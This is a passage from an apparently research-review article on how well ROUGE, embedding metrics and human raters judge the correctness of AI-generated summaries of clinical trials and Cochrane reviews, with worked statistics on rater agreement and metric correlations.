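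In Li and colleagues' radiology test, BERTScore averaged 97.3 for the dangerous rewrites and 93.0 for the harmless ones. It scored the harmless rewrites much higher than ROUGE-L did, but was no better at ranking the dangerous ones below them. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), a study of machine translation, found an average BERTScore of 0.85 for translations with one critical error that distorted the sentiment of the original, and noted that the score does not adequately reflect a change of one word to its opposite.

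Some researchers average several metrics. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) tests error correction in medical notes and takes the mean of ROUGE-1, BERTScore and BLEURT, a model trained to predict human quality ratings. Averaging can reduce the effect of one metric's quirks, but it helps little when all the metrics underrate the same error.

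### Do meaning vectors separate a sentence from its negation?

Language models often represent opposite meanings similarly. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains that a model learns what a word means from the words that appear around it. "Effective" and "ineffective" appear in similar sentences, near the same drugs and diseases, so their representations end up close together. The representations of "I go to school" and its negation are also close together.

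Training a metric to recognize negation can correct part of this. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) collected about 69,000 sentence pairs, half of them negations and half faithful paraphrases, and trained a small version of BLEURT to score the negations 0 and the paraphrases 1. On a set of translations with deliberate errors, the new metric was about six times as sensitive to negation as the existing BLEURT-20 (0.93 against 0.15 on the test's scale). It remained weakly sensitive to replaced numbers (0.09 against 0.05), so it would still barely penalize a trial summary that reported "cut readmissions by 20 points" when the true figure was 5.

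Many software systems compare vectors for whole sentences to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested one such safety check, which was supposed to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction had drifted from the original. The check missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test. In one, an instruction about participants with chest tightness changed from "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug". The two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and the alarm was set to sound only below 0.60.

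Frias's explanation fits ROUGE equally well. People usually reverse a statement's meaning by changing a word or two, but paraphrase it by changing nearly all the words. In his material, a reversal shared about 72% of its distinct words with the original, and a faithful paraphrase about 6%. When he compared such pairs, most of the models he tested rated every reversal as closer to the original than any faithful paraphrase.

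He then built pairs in which reversals and restatements overlapped equally with the original. On these pairs, the two best of the nine model set-ups scored the faithful version higher in roughly 79–90% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. The set-up used in the failed safety check still performed at chance. The better vectors therefore carry information about negation, but differences in wording hide it unless they are controlled for, which they are not in generated conclusions. The best cutoff also varied widely with how much wording the texts shared, so no single threshold worked. The experiments are small, with 80 pairs in the main set, and use instructions and hypotheses rather than trial conclusions.

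The safety check did worse on a change from "must" to "should", or a change in a quantity, than on negation. A Cochrane conclusion that has lost its "may" or "probably" has changed in a similar way, by a single word.

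## How human raters judge correctness apart from quality

A false conclusion can score higher than a true one on ROUGE, so researchers ask people to judge whether a model has summarized a trial correctly. The judgments depend on the question. A rater asked whether a conclusion matches the trial has to look up the result, while a rater asked to score correctness out of five can rely on a general impression, which fluent text improves. In 2019, Shieh and colleagues asked medical students both kinds of question about their two versions of GPT-2, and the two sets of answers ranked the versions in opposite orders.

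### Ten students and fifty abstracts

The abstracts came from PubMed 200k RCT, a collection in which each sentence is labeled as background, objective, methods, results or conclusions. Other researchers had built it to train sentence classifiers, but the labels also let Shieh and colleagues automatically remove each conclusion and use it as the reference summary. The table gives average ROUGE scores, out of 100, on the held-out abstracts, with hints of up to five words from the human conclusion.

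| Model | Hint words | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 0 | 27.1 | 7.6 | 21.9 |
| Pointer-generator | 1 | 26.9 | 8.2 | 22.6 |
| GPT-2 | 0 | 30.3 | 11.3 | 25.1 |
| GPT-2 | 1 | 31.6 | 11.9 | 26.7 |
| GPT-2 | 3 | 29.9 | 11.6 | 25.9 |
| GPT-2 | 5 | 29.8 | 11.3 | 25.9 |
| GPT-2, results section only | – | 24.2 | 6.8 | 20.7 |

The hint, the first word of the human-written conclusion, can give away part of the answer. "The" or "This" gives away little, but the reference for the smoking trial opens with "Smoking", and the reference for a trial of two heartburn drugs opens with "Roxatidine", the drug its authors went on to recommend. In actual use there would be no human conclusion to take a word from, so the results without a hint are a better guide to how GPT-2 would perform.

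The ten students had all studied biostatistics and epidemiology. Each answered five classification questions and five rating questions. Every question showed a source with four conclusions: one written by a human, two by GPT-2 (with and without the hint) and one by the pointer-generator with the hint. The researchers shuffled the order and put everything in lower case, since GPT-2 wrote capitals and the pointer-generator didn't.

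In the classification questions, students said whether each conclusion matched the source ("true" or "false") and whether it reported a statistically significant effect. Students could also answer "not applicable".

| Conclusion by | True, effect | True, no effect | False, claims an effect | False, denies an effect | Not applicable | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator, hint | 15 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 24 | 36% |
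| GPT-2, no hint | 24 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 14 | 54% |
| GPT-2, hint | 26 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 64% |
| Human authors | 32 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 86% |

The accuracy figure counts "not applicable" as wrong, so the human conclusions reach only 86% although no student called any of them false. GPT-2 scored higher than the pointer-generator because it wrote more conclusions that a student could classify at all, while the pointer-generator often broke off or never stated a result. But GPT-2 produced no fewer false conclusions. The students called 8 of the pointer-generator's conclusions false, compared with 9 of GPT-2's without the hint and 8 with it. This matters because a doctor would not act on an unfinished sentence but might believe a false one.

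Fifty abstracts are also too few to tell the two GPT-2 versions apart. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 40–67% for GPT-2 without the hint and 50–76% with it. The same students read both conclusions for each abstract, which allows a more sensitive paired comparison, but the totals differ by only five. Even if the hint had corrected five conclusions and made none wrong, an exact test would give p = 0.06. The error rate on trials without an effect is even less certain, since 5 of 11 with the hint is compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 72%.

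Weak conclusions can also be marked true under the loose labels. For the heartburn trial, GPT-2 without the hint only copied a statement from the results that both drugs "significantly improved the heartburn score". The student marked it true although it leaves out the comparison between the drugs.

### Marks out of five

The rating questions asked for marks from 1 to 5 on correctness, quality and overall impression.

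| Conclusion by | Correctness | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator, hint | 3.02 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| GPT-2, no hint | 3.42 | 3.66 | 3.52 |
| GPT-2, hint | 3.30 | 3.94 | 3.50 |
| Human authors | 3.92 | 4.08 | 3.98 |

On the rating questions, the hint raised GPT-2's average mark for quality by 0.28 and lowered its average mark for correctness by 0.12, although the version with the hint had come out ahead on the classification questions. Both changes may be due to chance. Shieh and colleagues do not report how much the marks varied, but if they varied by about a point, as marks on such scales often do, two averages of 50 marks would have to differ by about 0.4 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The rating questions also used their own randomly chosen abstracts, which could account for some of the disagreement with the classification questions.

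The comparison between the old network and GPT-2 with the hint is more reliable. Quality rose by 1.08 points and correctness by only 0.28, so most of the improvement the students noticed was in the writing.

The scale also understates differences in correctness. The students classed only 36% of the pointer-generator's conclusions as true, yet the model averaged 3.02 for correctness, less than a point below the human authors. A score of 3 can mean "half right", "I can't tell" or "reads oddly", and the average doesn't show which.

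### Why good prose earns marks for truth

The halo effect occurs when a favourable impression of one trait raises the marks for another. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) warns that raters confuse fluency with truth in this way. Its sample of 19 papers from leading medical journals included 9 that used impression-based scales to judge factual correctness and completeness.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked paid online raters to mark errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. A separate group gave the same texts an overall score. Factual errors lowered that score much less than a refusal to answer did. The researchers also included some responses that a model had written to a different request. The instructions told raters to judge the facts regardless of the request, so these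 responses should have lost marks only for irrelevance to the request and inconsistency with it. Raters also marked them down for factual errors, apparently because they had already decided the responses were bad.

In a further test, hidden instructions made the models write either cautiously or assertively. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error and compared their results with the raters' marks. Raters missed factual errors overall, and missed more of them in assertive text. They marked more factual errors in the cautious texts than in the ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Medically trained raters may be harder to sway. But if the same bias affects ratings of trial summaries, raters will judge a model more accurate when it turns "may reduce readmission" into "reduces readmission".

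### Experts who preferred the machine's version

Choosing the better of two summaries is quicker than marking either one, and many studies rely on it. *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (Hsu, Mei and Wang, 2025) is unusual in measuring preference and correctness separately. The researchers tested whether a model writes a better summary of many studies when somebody first sorts the studies under headings. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Mistral-7B, a small open model, summarised the evidence on 30 Cochrane topics from a one-sentence claim for each study. For comparison, the researchers used the main results and authors' conclusions from the Cochrane abstracts.

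Four people with advanced degrees in biomedical subjects compared pairs of summaries without knowing who or what had written them, and chose which one they preferred overall and which was clearer. Two other people compared each summary with ten of the source abstracts and rated how accurately it reflected each abstract's key claim on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Summary | Preferred overall | Clearer | Correctness (1–5) |
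|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane abstract | 20% | 9% | 2.30 |
| GPT-4, sorted by a model | 57% | 52% | 3.09 |
| Claude 3, sorted by a model | 58% | 76% | 3.08 |
| Mistral-7B, unsorted | 36% | 30% | 3.18 |
| Mistral-7B, sorted by a model | 39% | 41% | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B, sorted by experts | 37% | 37% | 3.27 |
| Mistral-7B, combined heading by heading | 58% | 62% | 2.70 |

Hsu and colleagues found no correlation between correctness and reader preference over the whole data set. Readers chose the Cochrane abstracts in a fifth of their comparisons and almost always found them more complex than the alternative. Of the four Mistral versions, readers liked the last one best by a wide margin, although it scored about half a point lower for correctness than the two most accurate versions.

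The raters judged whether a summary reflected each study's own claim, which is the wrong standard for a summary of many trials because a good review often shouldn't reflect every one. In the drug B example, a rater who compared the reviewer's correct conclusion, no clear benefit, with each of the four abstracts would have to mark it down three times. The models, by contrast, had worked directly from a list of single-study claims. The 2.30 therefore doesn't show that Cochrane's authors were less accurate than Mistral.

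### What a preference measures

Reader preferences are useful for comparing two accurate summaries, because the clearer one is more likely to help. But a reader who sees only "OXC was not effective" and "This study suggests that OXC is effective" cannot tell which is true.

Preferences also depend on the purpose of the human text. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists each wrote 200 to 300 words on a clinical question for other doctors, then judged colleagues' answers beside those of three models from early 2025. This time the human text was preferred, with 26 of 50 first choices among four candidates. Yet its average correctness score was 9.14 out of 10, almost the same as the 9.12 for Anthropic's Sonnet. The specialists valued doses, well-chosen references and clinical judgement,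 which a correctness score doesn't cover.

Two larger collections of clinicians' preferences show the same gap between preference and accuracy, though they cover answers to medical questions rather than trial summaries. In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians compared answers to their own questions and explained 153 of their choices. About a third of the explanations cited depth and detail, and about a fifth cited accuracy. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) compares 26,804 blinded choices with separate ratings for accuracy and harm. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on accuracy in 18.4% of its ratings, while DeepSeek-Chat, third in preference, failed in 3.3%. The models did not all answer the same mix of questions, so these figures don't rank them by safety, but they do show that a preference ranking can't be used as a safety record.

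### Questions that send the rater back to the trial

A rating study should therefore ask about each part of a finding separately. *FactPICO* has a usable scale, which rates each reported result as accurate, vague or slightly inaccurate, critically inaccurate, or missing. The table applies this scale to a conclusion about the invented trial of drug A: "Drug A significantly reduced readmission in adults with heart failure and was well tolerated."

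| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Population | Slightly inaccurate: the patients were 65 or over and had just left hospital |
| Intervention | Accurate |
| Comparison | Missing |
| Outcome | Vague: no mention of six months |
| Direction and significance | Critically inaccurate: fewer patients returned, but the difference was not significant |
| Certainty | Critically inaccurate: one trial, with an interval that includes no effect |
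| Side effects | Critically inaccurate: dizziness was twice as common |
| Quality, marked separately | 5 out of 5 |

In *LongEval* (2023), a study of long summaries, raters agreed more when they judged short pieces than when they judged a whole summary. Judging short pieces also gave more precise estimates of each system's performance.

To judge correctness, a rater needs to see a source that contains the facts being checked. The students in Shieh and colleagues' study read the same text as the models, without the methods section, so they could not have checked a dose that appeared only there. For a summary of several trials, the source should include the pooled analysis and its certainty grades. Otherwise the rater has to estimate the combined result and its certainty from the individual trials.

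Raters need enough medical and statistical training to know that p = 0.07 is not evidence that a treatment has no effect. A biomedical degree may be enough for matching a sentence to a result, but judging how a doctor would act on the sentence requires a clinician.

Raters should not know which text came from a model. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies and found that only 41 (29%) reported blinding their raters. Knowing the author can change the result. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 55% of readers who knew who had written each of three versions of a research abstract chose the one written by a person and edited by a model, while readers who had to guess showed no significant preference. Hiding the names may not be enough. Lozano and colleagues' specialists identified the human summary 64%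 of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance, and some of their preference for it may have been loyalty to human writers.

### Measuring agreement between raters

When only one person reads each conclusion, nobody can tell careful judgements from careless ones. In the 2019 study, ten students read five abstracts each, for a total of 50, so each abstract apparently had only one reader. The study gives no figure for agreement. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), five clinicians checked an automatic scoring method, but each read different cases, so the researchers could not estimate how often the clinicians would have agreed.

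The usual measure is Cohen's kappa (κ), which discounts the agreement two raters would reach by chance. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a comparison of such measures, gives the formula:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors each classify the same 50 conclusions as correct or incorrect, once for a mediocre model and once for a good one.

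| | Mediocre model | Good model |
|---|---|---|
| Both say correct | 27 | 39 |
| Only doctor 1 says correct | 5 | 5 |
| Only doctor 2 says correct | 5 | 5 |
| Both say incorrect | 13 | 1 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 54% | 79% |
| Kappa | 0.57 | 0.05 |

For the mediocre model, each doctor says "correct" 64% of the time. Two people answering at random at that rate would both say "correct" in 0.64 × 0.64 = 41% of cases and both say "incorrect" in 0.36 × 0.36 = 13%, so they would agree 54% of the time. The doctors agree 80% of the time, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or 0.57. On a common scale this is "moderate" agreement, though *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how surgeons read scans, notes that the scale's categories are arbitrary.

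For the good model the doctors agree just as often, but kappa falls almost to zero, because two people who nearly always say "correct" will agree most of the time by chance. This happened in *Beyond accuracy*, where three trained, blinded experts rated models' answers on care after childbirth. In one part of the study, their reliability was poor for correctness and safety. *Beyond accuracy* links this to the high scores most answers received. A study of a good model should therefore report the raw counts beside kappa and include enough flawed conclusions to test whether the raters notice them.

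For marks on an ordered scale, a weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With quadratic weights, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. Hsu and colleagues used quadratic weights to compare their experts with GPT-4 as an LLM judge, which received the same questions and abstracts. Agreement was 0.50 for coverage (whether the summary included each study's key claim), 0.35 for correctness and 0.04 for coherence. GPT-4's average correctness marks were also 0.7 to 0.9 points above the experts' for every kind of summary. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 aligns well with experts on correctness, which is hard to accept with a kappa of 0.35. GPT-4's published averages for coverage and correctness are also identical in all seven rows, so either it did not distinguish the two questions or a column was copied by mistake.

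The four experts in Hsu and colleagues' study agreed modestly on which summary they preferred overall (kappa 0.38), but no better than chance on which was more relevant to the topic (kappa −0.03).

Tam and colleagues recommend at least 130 samples and six raters for clinical uses, with training, discussion and repeated rounds until kappa reaches 0.7. As the example shows, raters may be unable to reach that threshold when the model is good. Raters who discuss cases until they agree should also report their agreement before discussion. The figure of 130 is based on the sample sizes of earlier studies, not on a calculation of how many a study needs. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between accuracies of 54% and 64% requires about 380 conclusions from each model if the models are given different abstracts. Using the same abstracts for both can reduce that number, and the size of the reduction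 depends on how often the models make errors on the same trials.

Using several raters per conclusion also helps. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), seven physicians judged whether summaries of hospital stays contained particular facts. A single physician's agreement with the majority was 0.67 (confidence interval 0.49 to 0.83), so one doctor is a rather uncertain substitute for a panel.

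### Rating possible harm

An error count gives the same weight to a misstated number of trials as to a reversed result. For this reason, Tang and colleagues had specialists rate potential harm separately, but few studies do. Of the 71 studies reviewed in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026), 12 assessed whether an answer could harm someone. Most used five raters or fewer.

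A harm question should name the reader and the decision, as in "If a doctor relied on this sentence alone, what might happen to the patient, and how serious would it be?" For the conclusion about drug A, a rater might answer that a doctor could prescribe it to a frail patient without mentioning dizziness, and that the patient could fall. Tam and colleagues suggest a scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which grades how severe the harm is and whether anyone could have prevented it. These ratings are still guesses about behaviour. A more direct test would be to have some clinicians read the generated conclusion and others read a careful one, then compare their judgements of the treatment, as Boutron and colleagues did with spun abstracts.

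## How far ROUGE agrees with human raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive. Wallace and colleagues spent nearly $2,000 on ratings for 100 Cochrane reviews, while a computer can score thousands of summaries with ROUGE at almost no cost. If ROUGE scores rose and fell with human judgements of correctness, researchers could use them instead. Two studies of Cochrane reviews tested whether single summaries with higher ROUGE scores tend to be more correct, and whether average scores rank whole systems in the same order as the raters do. Both studies measured agreement by correlation, which runs from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement).

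### Five systems with almost the same score

Wallace and colleagues' five systems were versions of BART, a language model from 2019, fine-tuned on 3,619 Cochrane reviews to write the authors' conclusions from the titles and abstracts of the trials. BART reads at most 1,024 tokens, so most of the text for a typical review did not fit. One version had extra training on about 60,000 full trial reports, and three more started from that version. For the first of these three, software marked the PICO elements and main findings in the input. For the second, it put large, well-run trials first, and for the third it did both.

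A doctor rated 500 summaries, five for each of 100 reviews, without knowing which system had written them. The last two columns count the summaries that scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for fluency and for agreement with the findings in the Cochrane conclusion.

| Version | ROUGE-L, development set | ROUGE-L, test set | Fluent (of 100) | Agrees with reference (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.264 | 0.265 | 90 | 40 |
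| Extra training on trial reports | 0.263 | 0.269 | 97 | 34 |
| Marked-up input | 0.268 | 0.266 | 96 | 54 |
| Large, well-run trials first | 0.267 | 0.267 | 93 | 46 |
| Both changes | 0.265 | 0.265 | 88 | 47 |

Marking up the input raised the number of summaries that agreed with the reference from 34 to 54, but ROUGE-L rose by only 0.005 on the development set and fell by 0.003 on the test set. The ratings come from the development set, where ROUGE-L ranks the five versions in nearly the same order as the doctor did. On the test set, the version with the fewest correct summaries has the highest ROUGE-L. Differences this small can change the order by chance, so neither ordering is strong evidence for or against ROUGE.

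The test on single summaries is more informative. Wallace and colleagues used regression to predict the doctor's rating from ROUGE-L. Higher scores went with better ratings, but not significantly (p of about 0.18). With 500 summaries, that p-value corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, with a confidence interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.15. This rules out a strong relation, though a weak one may exist. The comparison was also fair to ROUGE, because the doctor's rating and the ROUGE score both measured each summary against the same Cochrane conclusion.

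The human ratings were unreliable. The researchers tried out three people with medical training and rejected two who gave uniformly high scores, even to summaries that plainly contradicted the reference. The third agreed reasonably well with one of the researchers, also a doctor, on a pilot set of 50 summaries (kappa 0.535). On a second set of 50, kappa was only 0.04, and the researcher's scores averaged 1.62 points higher than the third rater's.

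In many of the disagreements, the reference described the evidence as unreliable but hinted at a small benefit. If the generated summary said only that the evidence was unreliable, one rater could reasonably score it as full agreement and another could mark it down. Unlike uniform strictness, inconsistent scoring weakens a correlation. Even if inconsistency had halved the true correlation, ROUGE-L would still account for less than 2% of the variation in correctness.

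### Six systems and eight questions

Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, ran a larger test on the same kind of data. They took six systems from a 2022 public contest in summarising Cochrane reviews, whose leaderboard used ROUGE among its scores. Two people with undergraduate training in biomedicine rated 597 of the systems' summaries, answering eight questions that compared each one with the Cochrane conclusion. Both people rated the same 70 of these summaries, which shows how far they agreed.

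| Question | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the summary fluent? | 87% | 0.52 |
| Is the population the same? | 56% | 0.33 |
| Is the intervention the same? | 77% | 0.60 |
| Is the outcome the same? | 36% | 0.24 |
| Direction of effect in the reference | 90% | 0.85 |
| Direction of effect in the generated summary | 90% | 0.78 |
| Strength of the claim in the reference | 54% | 0.30 |
| Strength of the claim in the generated summary | 90% | 0.77 |

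The researchers turned the answers into four scores: fluency, agreement on population, intervention and outcome (PIO), agreement on direction, and agreement on strength. They then correlated these with automatic scores. The last three rows below are for automatic scores that compare a single vector for each whole text, using models with different training.

| Automatic score | Direction | PIO | Fluency | Strength |
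|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.007 | −0.010 | −0.014 | −0.035 |
| BERTScore | 0.036 | 0.022 | 0.000 | −0.033 |
| Vectors, trained on inference | −0.011 | 0.053 | −0.026 | −0.063 |
| Vectors, trained on inference and similarity | 0.001 | 0.066 | −0.042 | −0.056 |
| Vectors, trained to check scientific claims | −0.017 | 0.142 | −0.051 | −0.093 |

With 597 summaries, the confidence interval for the correlation between ROUGE and direction runs from about −0.07 to 0.09. A summary with a high ROUGE score was therefore about as likely to have the direction wrong as one with a low score. Poor rating can't explain this, because direction was among the questions the raters agreed on most. The PIO result is weaker evidence, since the raters gave the same answer about the outcome only 36% of the time. But the PIO ratings were not pure noise, because a score that compares PIO elements directly had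 a correlation of 0.36 with them.

### Ranking the systems

Researchers use ROUGE more often to rank systems than to judge single summaries. To get a human ranking, Wang and colleagues showed five raters a reference with two generated summaries and asked which one reflected the reference more accurately. They combined the 452 answers into one ranking. The table compares this ranking with those by ROUGE (averaged over the three variants) and by PIO agreement, where 1 is best.

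| System | ROUGE | Preference | Difference squared | PIO | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-1 | 5 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| BART-large | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| LED-base-16k | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| SciSpace | 2 | 6 | 16 | 6 | 16 |
| BART (baseline) | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Sum | | | 34 | | 58 |

Spearman's rank correlation for n systems is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

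For ROUGE and preference this gives 1 − 204/210, or 0.03, and for ROUGE and PIO agreement 1 − 348/210, or −0.66. With only six systems, the second figure is not strong enough evidence that ROUGE favours systems that get the patients, treatments and outcomes wrong. If the six systems were ranked at random, a correlation at least that far from zero would turn up about one time in six. A correlation between two rankings of six systems has to be about 0.89 or stronger to be significant at the 5% level.

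The correlation with preference is just as fragile. ITTC-1 and SciSpace account for almost all of the disagreement, and without them ROUGE and the raters rank the other four systems in the same order. The contest's leaderboard, which used ROUGE-L on the full test set, ranked BART-large last of the six instead of third, and its order correlates with preference at −0.26. The human ranking was also unstable. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the preferences, the new rankings correlated with the original at only 0.72 on average. Such uncertainty is common in this kind of test. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic scores, cites earlier work that found wide confidence intervals for correlations between summarisation metrics and human judgements.

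We therefore can't conclude from the rankings that ROUGE orders systems backwards, but a team choosing a system by its ROUGE score would have picked ITTC-2, which came last on both direction and strength. The five raters did little better. Although they were asked about accuracy, they placed ITTC-2 second, and their combined order followed fluency (0.71) much more closely than direction (0.03).

### The same phrase in two summaries out of three

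ITTC-2 wrote "there is insufficient evidence to support the use" in 65% of its summaries, which may explain its poor results on direction. The table gives the share of each system's summaries that contain that system's most repeated eight-word phrase. For every system except the baseline, the phrase was the one quoted above or a close variant. The baseline's was "there is insufficient evidence from randomised controlled trials".

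| Writer | Summaries with the phrase | Rank by ROUGE | Rank by direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LED-base-16k | 9.4% | 4 | 1 |
| ITTC-1 | 18.7% | 5 | 3 |
| BART-large | 22.8% | 3 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 55.5% | 2 | 4 |
| BART (baseline) | 59.1% | 6 | 5 |
| ITTC-2 | 65.1% | 1 | 6 |
| Cochrane authors | 1.5% | – | – |

Some seven-word phrases appeared in up to 70% of a system's summaries. Almost none of the long repeated phrases came from the trial abstracts, but up to 90% of them also occurred in the Cochrane conclusions used to train the systems. The models had learned common wording and used it up to 500 times as often as the human authors did. Word-by-word training encourages models to fall back on common phrases, and here those phrases contain findings, so a system that writes "insufficient evidence" about a treatment with a clear benefit has misreported the review.

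ROUGE can't detect that the system repeats the phrase across summaries, because it compares each summary only with its own reference. The phrase may even raise ROUGE scores, since many Cochrane reviews do find too little evidence and say so in similar words. BERTScore has the same limitation and ranked ITTC-2 second.

Ranking the six systems by how seldom they repeated their most common phrase gives nearly the same order as ranking them on direction, with a correlation of 0.94. That passes the threshold for six systems, but the pattern was noticed only after the results were known and might not hold for other systems. Counting repeated phrases across a few hundred outputs is still an easy check, and it needs no reference summaries.

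### The case for ROUGE

ROUGE agrees with human raters in some comparisons. In the 2019 study of single trials, both ROUGE and the medical students ranked GPT-2 above the older pointer-generator network. Wang and colleagues note that ROUGE also correlates with human preferences for news summaries, whether of one article or several. This is probably because news summarisers differ mostly in which facts they pick, which ROUGE roughly measures. Summaries of a Cochrane review, however, all concern the same treatment and patients, and often differ in a few words that change the reported result.

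ROUGE also separates good systems from very bad ones. In *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, Baumgärtel, Bono and colleagues (2026) tested 62 methods, from simple word counting to GPT-5, on 1,000 abstracts. They ranked the methods on 12 automatic scores, including three kinds of ROUGE, using the bullet-point highlights written by each paper's authors as references. Eight experts then rated summaries from the two best and two worst methods without knowing which method had written each one.

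The experts gave the top two methods, both Mistral models, 4.6 out of 5 for factual consistency, and the bottom two 2.2 and 1.4. These ratings support the ranking at its extremes but can't confirm the order of the 58 methods in between. The experts found no significant difference between the top two.

The combined ranking includes other scores besides ROUGE, but another comparison comes closer to testing ROUGE itself. Three language models graded summaries from all 62 methods, and their ranking of the methods correlated at 0.75 with the ranking by ROUGE and two similar word-overlap scores. The models' grades seem to reflect a single general impression of quality rather than correctness in particular. Baumgärtel and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to clinical trial data.

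These results disagree with the two Cochrane studies less than they seem to. Almost any score will separate systems that write near-gibberish from systems that write well. Wallace and colleagues' five systems were all fluent and on topic, so the main thing left to measure was whether the findings were right.

### Current models

No one seems to have repeated Wang and colleagues' test on Cochrane reviews with models from 2026. The closest successor is the 2025 study by Hsu and colleagues, where ROUGE correlated at 0.59 with the experts' ratings for correctness, much better than in the earlier studies. However, Hsu and colleagues calculated ROUGE differently, as the share of the source's words that the summary recovered. The raters also compared each summary with individual studies, so both ROUGE and the ratings favoured summaries that repeated their sources at length.

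*Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* reports a similar pattern for summaries of patient records. The ranking of six open models, including Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, by ROUGE-1 almost matches the experts' ranking for relevance (a rank correlation of 0.94). Here too, ROUGE was calculated against the source because no reference summaries existed. ROUGE calculated this way can show that a model kept close to the record, but not that a conclusion drawn from several trials is right.

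Studies of other kinds of text are less favourable to ROUGE. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 automatic scores on more than 1,500 rated summaries of news, scientific, government and legal documents, and found that ROUGE correlated weakly or negatively with human judgements. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) examined models' reasoning about medical questions. Correlations with experts' judgements ranged from −0.17 to 0.45 for ROUGE-L and four similar scores.

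One reason ROUGE can disagree with human raters is that newer models no longer imitate the references. Systems fine-tuned on Cochrane conclusions learn to write like Cochrane authors, which raises their ROUGE scores, while a prompted model writes in its own style. Nguyen and colleagues point out that people strongly preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of older fine-tuned models, although GPT-3 had much lower ROUGE scores. Among prompted models, differences in ROUGE scores can disappear, as they did between the three set-ups Tang and colleagues compared.

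A second reason is that the score depends heavily on who wrote the reference, as *References Matter* (2025) shows. In three collections where several people had summarised the same text, human summaries scored against one another averaged a ROUGE-L of only 25 to 29 out of 100. For news articles, the ROUGE-1 scores of human summaries of the same article differed by about 35 points on average, while the scores of competing systems differed by less than 20. Swapping one reference for another often changed which system scored highest.

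The same study collected new ratings for four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and found weak or no correlation between the automatic scores and the ratings. The models' average ratings were all between 4.1 and 4.8 out of 5, so there was little difference for any score to detect.

### Reading a low score and a high one

A low ROUGE score is informative when the systems write in a similar style and the reviews, references and software are the same. If a new version of a fine-tuned model scores 0.12 where the old one scored 0.27, something has probably broken. The model may be cutting its sentences short or reading the wrong abstracts, and it is worth reading a few dozen summaries to find out.

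Outside those conditions, a low ROUGE score is weak evidence that a summary is bad. Wallace and colleagues' systems scored about 0.27 on ROUGE-L, roughly what human writers score against one another in *References Matter*. The texts differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the human scores show that a good summary can score this low. A prompted model may score below a fine-tuned one only because it words its summaries differently.

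A high ROUGE score shows that a summary is on topic and uses the expected phrases, and ITTC-2 met both conditions while doing worst on direction. A high score may also reflect content that the model had no way of knowing. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* separates the facts in doctors' hospital summaries into those the researchers could trace to the model's input and the majority, which they couldn't. For a general-purpose model, ROUGE-L correlated at 0.49 with how well the generated text matched the untraceable facts, and at only 0.10 with how well it matched the traceable ones. For a medical model, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.21.

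Trial conclusions have the same weakness whenever their authors add background knowledge, as in the theophylline trial.

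## Automatic checks that test the findings instead of the wording

Overlap metrics give every word the same weight, so the few words that carry a trial's result barely affect the score. Other automatic checks extract information from a conclusion, such as the direction of effect, the patients and outcomes, or each separate claim, and compare it with the trial or a human-written conclusion. Early versions did only slightly better than ROUGE. In the newest, a language model judges one claim at a time and agrees with doctors about as often as doctors agree with each other, but the scores built from its judgements are easy to misread.

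### Classifying the direction of effect

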